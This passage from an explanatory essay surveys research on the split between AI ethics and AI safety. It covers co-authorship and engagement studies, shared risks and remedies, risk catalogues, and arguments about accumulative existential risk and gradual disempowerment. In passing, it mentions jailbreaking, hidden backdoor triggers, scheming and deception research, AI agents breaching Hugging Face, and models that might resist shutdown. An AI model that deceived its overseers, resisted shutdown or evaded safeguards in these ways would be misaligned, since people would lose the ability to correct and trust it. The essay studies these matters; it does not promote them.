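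Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of the repeat authors were, because a single mixed paper, or one paper on each side, was enough to put someone in that group. With half the regular authors having worked on both subjects, it seems odd that 83.1% of links stay within a group. The three homophily figures match, to the last decimal, those for a network with two groups and no mixed one, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. They don't explain which. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to cross between fields, while assigning them to a side would hide the fact that they work on both.

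The labels also make co-authors look more alike than they are. A researcher's label is based on all their papers, including those written with the co-author they are being compared to. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, the joint paper supplies half the evidence for both labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it separates each label from the papers it was based on. A fairer test would label each co-author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

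Definitions matter even more. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study of 69,290 conference papers, re-sorted 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had used. It defined AI safety more narrowly, to cover mainly highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. 81.1% of the papers labelled ethics kept their label, but only 27.3% of those labelled safety did. Most of the papers that lost the safety label dealt with reliability, such as keeping an image classifier accurate on unusual pictures, or with ordinary machine learning.

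Roytburg and Miller's broader definition is defensible, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also included robustness. But many people on the safety side of their map may have little interest in extinction. The map therefore partly measures the distance between AI ethics and technical machine learning in general, and that distance would probably exist without any debate about superintelligence.

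The separation is probably real, because a gap between 17 and 49 crossing links per hundred is too large for loose keywords alone to explain easily. Its exact size is much less certain. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't establish this. A lawyer who studies welfare decisions and an engineer who tests robots may have no reason to write a paper together, yet either could still read and use the other's work.

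### How each field's papers treat the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of attention in 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics half contains all the papers presented at FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they built the safety half from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 laboratories and research groups, along with some individual researchers.

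A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's arguments. The second, integration, measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Counting scores of 3 or 4 as high gives four modes:

- Disengagement: both scores are low.
- Compartmentalized coexistence: the paper combines the two fields' concerns but does not discuss the other field's arguments. One example used a public deliberation exercise to choose rules for a language model.
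- Critical bridging: both scores are high.
- Radical confrontation: the paper addresses the other field's arguments mainly to reject them. One ethics paper dismissed worries about loss of control as "an extremely premature set of concerns".

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The next table shows the rest, with each number's share of its own field in brackets.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
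|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, and safety papers were about twice as likely to fall into each of the other two modes. Sixty percent of safety papers never mentioned the other field, compared with 75% of ethics papers. A safety researcher could see these differences as openness, but an ethics researcher could answer that safety researchers borrow fairness as a topic without responding to the criticism that comes with it, which is what coexistence means. The study may also have missed hostility from the safety side, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts and much of the safety community's debate takes place on web forums.

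Some of the 59 bridging papers are about the divide itself, including the proposals by Prunkl and Whittlestone and by Stix and Maas, so the two fields solve a technical problem together in fewer than 59 papers. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning or human values, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers on these topics typically apply a method from AI safety, such as training a model on human preferences, to a question from AI ethics, such as whose preferences should count. No bridging papers dealt with making systems robust to errors or attacks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers.

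Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the positions that the 163 papers in the three rare modes took on the risks and remedies they discussed. Of the 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions, and only 17 (1.4%) were outright rejections. Even researchers who attack the other field's priorities seem to accept most of the individual risks and remedies they write about, though nobody compared the model's codes with an independent human reading.

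### What "disengaged" means

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the model applied the label to any paper with two low scores. Someone who proposes a better way to measure bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover, and leaving it out isn't a refusal. Most papers in any science ignore most neighbouring subjects. The study doesn't compare these fields with another pair, such as AI ethics and medical ethics, so it can't show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

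The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: 172 that the model had first placed in a rare mode and 100 from the disengaged group. They measured agreement between their scores and the model's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is only fair to moderate. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are weaker evidence that the scoring is reliable, because the model's reasons influenced the revised scores.

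The check of disengaged papers was also small. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, up to about 3% of the whole disengaged group, or roughly 100 papers, could still be wrong. That is more than the 59 papers counted as bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, because they found it unclear how it differs from other safety work. This approach is one of the most likely places to find bridging, so the true share may be higher than the one in the table.

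In one sign of convergence, the study found that the language of the two fields has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed, since they make all scientific prose sound more alike.

### Seven problems that both fields discuss

To compare subjects, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made separate lists of 60 risk categories for AI ethics and 56 for AI safety. They could label a paper from one field with a category from the other field's list, and these cases showed where the fields overlap. The two researchers highlight seven shared problems. The table pairs each problem with the closest category on each list and gives the number of times that category came up.

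| Shared problem | Ethics list | Safety list |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained models | Missing or unusable explanations: 152 | Lack of interpretability: 132 |
| Misspecified systems | Incorrect encoding of values: 195 | Incorrect system requirements: 88 |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Unreliable benchmarks: 46 | Inflated or irreproducible results: 123 |
| Weak governance | Gaps in liability and accountability: 161 | No matching category |
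| Opaque data | Unclear origins of data and models: 92 | Accidental privacy or copyright violations: 36 |
| Changed conditions after training | Loss of fairness: 31 | Shifts in the data: 119 |
| Malicious use | Jailbreaking and cyberattacks: 7 | Jailbreaking: 82 |

Both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, but they usually want explanations for different people. In AI ethics, the explanation is for a person the system has judged, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why they were refused and what to change before applying again. In AI safety, it is for developers, who want to understand a model's internal workings well enough to notice and correct an unintended aim. One explanation rarely serves both purposes. The applicant can't use a diagram of the model's circuits, and a developer can't learn from "your income was too low" how the model will behave elsewhere. The fields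 do share some methods, and researchers now present mathematical work on models' internal workings at ethics conferences.

A misspecified system does what its designers asked for instead of what they wanted. AI safety researchers tend to look for the fault in the system's goal or reward. AI ethics researchers more often find it in use, through miscommunication between people and software or a bias that appears only after release. The American health program that used past spending as a measure of medical need fits both descriptions.

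The fields come closest on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Researchers in both complain that test questions leak into training data, scores are inflated and tests measure the wrong thing. Ethics researchers want tests to reveal unfair outcomes, while safety researchers want them to reveal dangerous or uncontrollable abilities. Both groups doubt how much a score can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a safety paper which found that tools meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might be responding to whether the sentence contains a negation. They also cite a complaint from ethics research that a test can measure what a model does but not how it affects its users. In each field, about three quarters of the papers in the three rare modes discuss evidence for claims about safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider this the largest opportunity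 for joint work.

Researchers in both fields see the lack of common standards and international coordination as a governance risk. AI ethics papers mostly focus on who is accountable and who must pay when something goes wrong, while AI safety papers examine how rules can keep a system reliable from design to retirement. The fields differ in the same way over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A safety researcher worries that a criminal will remove the safeguards, while an ethics researcher may ask who is responsible for the modified copy, or whether closing the model would leave a few companies in charge.

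Both fields study opaque training data, but ethics researchers focus on consent and safety researchers on how the model behaves. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on medical records it found online. An ethics researcher would ask where the records came from, whether the patients agreed and whether any law forbade their use. A safety researcher would be more likely to test whether the chatbot had memorized the records and how they had changed what it could do.

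Systems can also fail because the world no longer resembles their training data. AI safety papers on this subject usually measure the loss of performance. For example, a diagnostic tool might be 95% accurate in one hospital and 85% accurate in another. An ethics researcher would ask how that loss is distributed among patients. If each hospital treats equal numbers of patients from two groups, accuracy could fall by two percentage points for one group and 18 for the other, and the average would still fall by ten.

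Malicious use is the least evenly shared of the seven categories. Safety researchers have studied jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, far more than ethics researchers have. Ethics researchers have long studied related subjects, such as immoral commands to robots and deepfakes that impersonate people, and have recently begun to study jailbreaking and the deliberate corruption of training data.

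A problem can matter greatly to both communities and still rarely appear on these lists. Sycophancy, which connects the two communities in the chatbot suicide cases, came up only five times on the safety list, as did the matching category on the ethics list, psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI.

### Shared remedies

The two communities' remedies overlap most in teaching AI systems about human values. AI ethics researchers have developed ways to learn what different groups of people value and to build the results into a system. AI safety researchers infer values from human behaviour or train models on people's judgements. Both approaches are needed, because someone has to decide whose judgements to train a model on, and surveying people's values doesn't by itself change how the model behaves.

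Audits are another remedy that both fields use. External and internal audits came up 153 times on the ethics list, and risk assessments and audits came up 150 times on the safety list. Both fields also work on protecting personal data. One method is machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular information from a trained model. An ethics researcher might use it to remove a person's private details, and a safety researcher might use it to remove instructions for making a weapon.

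Ethics and safety researchers use the same tools to explain a model's decisions, such as maps of the parts of an image that influenced a result, or examples of how a different input would have changed it. Ethics researchers use autoencoders, which compress information and then reconstruct it, to find bias in a model's internal representations, while safety researchers use them to identify the concepts a model uses. Both fields also study the mathematics behind AI and how people work with it, but ethics researchers have concentrated on harm to people who interact with AI, and safety researchers on systems that act alone or with each other.

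Fixing one field's problem can make the other's worse. Companies train models and filters to avoid toxic language, partly for safety. *Whose Safety?* found papers from several conferences showing that such measures harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, although a safety measure had caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical result that training a system to be both robust to interference and protective of privacy is harder than training it to be only one of these. They recommend systematic studies of how safeguards interact. Only about four of the 163 papers in the rare modes dealt with such interactions.

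Roytburg and Miller propose a test that would expose some of these conflicts. A model would have to resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly at the same time, so developers couldn't improve one result by quietly worsening the other. The test is practical for kinds of fairness that can be scored, but it would do little for a person who wants to contest a decision or who thinks the system shouldn't exist.

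The two fields approach outside oversight unevenly, although it seems an obvious subject for cooperation. Among bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discuss the knowledge and legal powers that public oversight needs, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. The subject is more common in AI ethics papers that confront AI safety, where seven of the 26 in this collection discuss it. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence that people can want similar powers for regulators and still argue about why.

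### Topics found almost only in one field

The two cases most often used to illustrate the two kinds of harm both fall outside the overlap between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several subjects almost only in ethics papers, including facial recognition, racial disparities, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and a person's ability to challenge an automated decision. AI ethics papers also focus much more on the environmental effects of AI, the working conditions of people who label its training data, and methods that involve affected people in a system's design.

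The topics on the safety side are catastrophic risk, AI agents that improve themselves or secretly cooperate, and hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Only safety papers discuss mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own. Methods for catching bad intentions in a model's written reasoning appear almost only in safety papers, as do attempts to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives.

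*Whose Safety?* gives some idea of how separate the two fields are on the subject of race. The study used a language model to sort titles and abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Eight of them mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the study's definitions assigned most work on social bias in language models to ethics. A check that didn't depend on those definitions gave a similar result. Of 254 papers from either field that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Because the study used only titles and abstracts, it would miss a discussion of race later in a paper.

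About 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. The two fields also rely on different evidence. Automated measurements appeared in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers, studies of people in about 1% and 11%, and audits in 0.4% and 5%. So even when two teams both study unreliable benchmarks, they can disagree about whether an interview with a user counts as evidence that a benchmark has failed.

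More surprisingly, few of the safety papers deal with catastrophe either. Research on controlling untrustworthy models, on scheming and deception, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on biological risk made up only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. The study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work on catastrophic risk, so 1.3% underestimates the share for the whole community. But someone who reads only the main conferences would see a field concerned mostly with the behaviour of current models.

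AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers at these conferences, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed roughly steady at between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics, but the steady share of ethics papers is some evidence against the idea that one field displaces the other, at least at academic conferences. Ethics might still have grown faster without the competition. At the general conferences, where most AI researchers publish, there were 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025.

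### Two catalogues of risk

Catalogues that try to list every AI risk offer another way to check the overlap. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, combined 74 lists into the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of 1,725 entries. Many entries are versions of the same risk because the original lists overlap. The database is still growing. It covered 65 lists according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and McCarron, in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, reports that nine more were added in December 2025.

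The repository sorts risks into seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human–computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides these into 24 subdomains. Five of the seven shared problems clearly fit this classification. Malicious use is a domain, and governance failure and lack of transparency are subdomains. Misspecified goals fall under AI systems that conflict with human aims, and changed conditions fall under lack of robustness. Unreliable benchmarks and opaque data have no subdomain of their own.

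The repository is evidence that both communities' concerns can fit in one scheme. It is weaker evidence that the communities think alike, because its editors combined the concerns themselves. They started it partly because people use the same name for different risks. "Privacy", for example, may mean that a model shouldn't reveal its training data, or that a government shouldn't watch its citizens. Counting papers or lists that mention privacy would make these look like the same concern.

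A second classification in the repository records what causes each risk, whether anyone intends it, and whether it occurs before or after a company releases the system. It therefore doesn't separate documented harms from anticipated ones. People can also disagree about the cause. Some would attribute the Hugging Face attack to the AI agents, and others to the company that built them. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded under "other", because the cause was unclear or involved both people and AI. They note that the original lists rarely explained how the two interact.

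How often a risk appears in the repository doesn't show how important it is either. A risk may be missing from most lists because it is unimportant, or because the lists are older than the evidence. Risks that arise when many AI agents interact appeared in only 7% of the lists, although the Hugging Face attack has shown that they are real. Similarly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only six of their 163 papers discussed whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

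The other catalogue is the International AI Safety Report, a review, led by Yoshua Bengio, of research on AI risks. Roytburg and Miller criticized the first edition, from January 2025, for concentrating on technical control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias and fairness. According to *Whose Safety?*, the 2026 edition groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Three of the seven shared problems fit these groups easily. Malicious use has its own group, and misspecified systems and failures under changed conditions are malfunctions.

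The other four are harder to place because they are mainly weaknesses in how people detect and correct harm. An unexplained model, an unreliable benchmark, data of unknown origin or a weak regulator can make almost any other risk worse, which helps explain why both communities discuss them. A person trying to prove that a hiring tool discriminates and a person trying to find out whether a model would resist shutdown both need access to the system, a valid test and someone with the power to act on the result, even if they disagree about which harm is worse.

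Neither catalogue is a fully independent check, because people who already favour a common list are more likely to write one. The 2026 edition's many authors include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as well as Carina Prunkl and Charlotte Stix, who had both written proposals for bringing the communities together. Stephen Casper worked on both catalogues.

Companies can also accept a long list of risks and act on only a few. Many developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* reports that these frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires a review by an independent ethics committee if there is unlawful discrimination at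 scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

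## The proposal that present harms can add up to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that discrimination and loss of control can be parts of one process, in which harms that nobody would call existential gradually weaken society until it can't survive a shock. Safety frameworks that cover loss of control but leave out discrimination treat the two as unrelated. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on documented harms may also be reducing the risk of catastrophe.

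### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the study of 3,555 papers, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single abrupt event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for more paperclips.

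On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She describes the process using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other:

1. Disturbance: AI systems cause local problems, such as false information or lost jobs.
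2. Spread: the problems travel along the connections between the economy, politics and the military.
3. Amplification: the problems make each other worse. For example, citizens resist surveillance, and the government responds with more of it.
4. Tipping point: society loses its ability to correct itself, and a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a simple model shows why amplification matters. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. The expected total from one initial failure is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. The total is 2 failures if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A society could therefore become much more fragile while daily life still looked fairly normal.

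### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, called "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines:

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
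- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
- Economic destabilization: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split world trade.
- Rights infringement: breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling are routine.

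Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recovery may be impossible because so many systems fail at once.

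Parts of this scenario have already begun. Police search billions of face photographs, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. But the attack in the scenario is so large that it might devastate a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms make the difference, Kasirzadeh would need a second scenario in which the same attack hits a more resilient world, which then recovers.

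She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because societies recovered from it.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and she calls for computer simulations and monitoring that would give early warning of a tipping point. Neither can yet be used to estimate the probability of the accumulative route. She concludes only that there is no inherent reason to think this route less plausible than the decisive one.

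### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a catastrophe could happen slowly, without a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI can do the necessary work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and anyone who keeps humans in charge is at a competitive disadvantage.

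In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People spend their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and businesses might increasingly serve other AI-run businesses.

Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would behave similarly. Its automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and might be able to stop a protest before it started.

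Culture has also had a natural limit, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them. But an idea that AI systems produced and passed on to each other could keep spreading however much it hurt people.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could end in human extinction.

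| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Many AI systems that do useful work |
| What drives it | The system's own goal | Harms that make each other worse | Competition to replace people |
| Final shock | The takeover itself | A trigger, such as a cyberattack | None needed |
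| Warning signs | Possibly none | Visible damage | Falling human influence, perhaps amid prosperity |

The last column is the hardest to connect to documented harms. Each step towards disempowerment might look like an improvement, such as cheaper goods or less crime, so a record of AI's victims could miss the process entirely. This also answers Richards and colleagues, who thought people would have chances to intervene before machines ran the whole economy. People might have many chances but see no good reason to take any.

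Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People have often resisted new technology, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood's writers demanded protection from AI in 2023. Countries also differ. The European Union's worker protections might cushion job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects several different outcomes instead of one global slide. In the model above, strikes, court rulings and repairs all lower *r*.

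Jedlička also claims that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risks worse. That is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop working. But when citizens in her account resist surveillance, the only result is more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why resistance might fail. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion, and security forces with advanced AI could suppress unrest. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring, since it includes major social conflict, which could cause a weakened society to collapse.

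### Fairness, accountability and concentrated power

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already suggested how problems of AI ethics could come to threaten human survival. They thought the AI systems of the time were too limited to endanger humanity, and that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency often put nobody in physical danger. But they raised the possibility that if AI gained far more influence over the world, failing to govern it ethically could become an existential danger, just as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public. For example, a loan program that nobody is accountable for harms its applicants, but the same lack of accountability could endanger everyone if the program controlled a country's food supply.

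Another argument is that both kinds of harm come from concentrated power. A few companies decide what to build and release, and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it, whether the product is a biased chatbot or an uncontrollable superintelligence. People can therefore campaign together to slow the companies down and put them under public control without agreeing on which danger is real.

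In a related criticism, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite". Co-author Kate Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction five years earlier.

This argument fits both Clearview and the attack on Hugging Face, since both involved a company exposing people to a risk they had no say in. It explains other cases less well. Local police made the wrongful arrests, often with software from companies much smaller than OpenAI. Gradual disempowerment could also result from competition among thousands of firms, none of which can keep humans in charge without falling behind, and breaking up the largest firms might make that competition fiercer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their scenario from one in which a few people hold all the power,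 because power could pass to AI systems that no person controls. Concentrated power is a good reason for the two communities to form a coalition, even though it doesn't cause every harm they study.

### Whether ordinary harms become existential

Calling ordinary harms existential could simply be a way to make them seem as urgent as extinction. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and that her scenario uses those that could seriously affect whole systems. However, she leaves it to other researchers to set the threshold, and without one, almost any harm could qualify.

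A stricter test is whether a harm changes society's chance of recovering from a shock. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a severe shock each year, and a healthy society has a 1-in-10,000 chance of never recovering from one. The total risk over 50 years is about 0.025%. If accumulated harms raise the chance of never recovering to 1 in 100, the total rises to about 2.5%, even though shocks are no more frequent. By this test, biased hiring software is an existential concern only if it affects society's chance of recovering, and nobody has measured whether it does.

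The wide definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose avoids the problem, since it covers discrimination whether or not discrimination could contribute to a collapse. It is a firmer basis for joining the two fields because it doesn't depend on an untested chain of causes. It also lets people justify helping a wrongly jailed person without claiming that the arrest might weaken civilization.

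Research on catastrophic risk has taken up the accumulative idea, but not always the concerns of AI ethics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, the permanent fixing of values, and growing dependence on machines. The list has no separate headings for discrimination or loss of privacy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a path to gradual loss of control that starts with AI displacing human workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive.

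*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes a more testable approach. It argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can lead people to overlook harm that builds up through everyday use. For example, chatbots that remember their users might strengthen the kind of feedback seen on social media. The paper treats this as a mechanism to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. Researchers could follow the same users for years and measure whether their trust in other people or their ability to judge evidence declines.

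### Whether fixing bias would reduce the risk of losing control

Fixing bias would do little directly to prevent a decisive loss of control. For example, making face recognition software fairer would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face.

The indirect benefits are more plausible. Kasirzadeh notes that methods developed for one kind of risk can carry over to the other, as when work on making models understandable for social reasons led to research on the inner workings of advanced systems. A regulator that learns to audit welfare software also gains staff and legal powers that it could use on more dangerous systems. But Critch and Krueger warn that a technique that works on today's AI may fail on more powerful systems and give people a false sense of security.

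If catastrophe comes from accumulated harms, the effect of fixing bias depends on how people fix it. Correcting unfair benefit decisions could help preserve trust in government. But making face recognition more accurate would also improve a tool for mass surveillance, which is one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Restricting the use of face recognition instead would limit both wrongful arrests and surveillance.

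### Remedies that work against each other

Kasirzadeh thinks the two routes need different kinds of governance. For decisive risk, she recommends central control like that used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring and emergency plans. Accumulative risk needs many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. She proposes combining the two approaches, with central oversight only for advanced AI.

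The combination could still create the problem it is meant to prevent. Suppose 20 companies are building advanced AI, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is about 18% a year. If a licensing scheme cut the number to three, the chance would fall to about 3%, but those three companies would control a technology that the whole economy might depend on. Kasirzadeh's proposal does not specify who would restrain the companies or the central body that oversees them.

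Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with redistribution. If AI replaces most workers, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Letting the government restrict harmful AI-made culture would also give it more power over what people think. Giving voters more power over the state would help with this, but any influence AI had on voters' opinions would then have more effect on the state.

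*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It also recommends that governments limit AI's influence and strengthen human control in the economy, culture and the state together, so that fixing the problem in one doesn't merely move it to another. But it admits that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

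### The joint statement of November 2025

Two works published in April 2025 became well known for their opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* described how superintelligence could transform the world within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually.

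That July, people from both sides attended a workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, failed to find any. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Many of the points concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The main ones are:

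- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.
- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine the models, and whistleblowers need better protection.
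- Governments need more technical expertise.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

They also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to make new scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029, but AI's results in mathematics had made that forecast outdated by late 2026.

They still disagreed about the longer term. Three members of the AI 2027 team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also thought other controls could do much to manage AI, whereas the AI 2027 team expected those controls to fail against superhuman systems that were not aligned. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also rejects classing some risks as "speculative" and giving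 them low priority.

None of the 11 points is about discrimination, privacy or wrongful arrests. One point's heading bars AI from making "important decisions", which could include cutting off a family's benefits, but the text beneath it is mostly about extreme cases, such as control over nuclear weapons or government decision-making. The transparency rules apply to companies at the frontier of AI, so they would not cover a police force that uses outdated face recognition.

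The gap is understandable, because the two teams were mainly arguing about how fast AI will advance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's shift away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects, the subject of their earlier project, AI Snake Oil. The statement is good evidence that people with very different forecasts can support the same policies, but much weaker evidence that AI ethics and AI safety agree.

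### Resilience as a defence against both routes

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations adapt. They place this position between two views they reject. One, which they attribute to both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and remake society. The other is that existing institutions should stay as they are and technology should fit around them.

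They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. Accumulative harms would weaken resilience, so strengthening it could help on either of Kasirzadeh's routes. A power grid that engineers can restart quickly is useful after an attack by a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped AI agent. Strengthening the grid also doesn't require limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, so it avoids one of the conflicts between remedies. Resilience would offer much less protection against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence, or against a gradual loss of influence that nobody recognized as an attack.

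The position is closer to documented harms than the joint statement was, because STABL plans to measure specific benefits and harms of AI. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also criticize people who try to limit the adoption of AI to preserve the status quo. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Many campaigners against police facial recognition see limiting its adoption as the remedy.

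## The European code and the British institute

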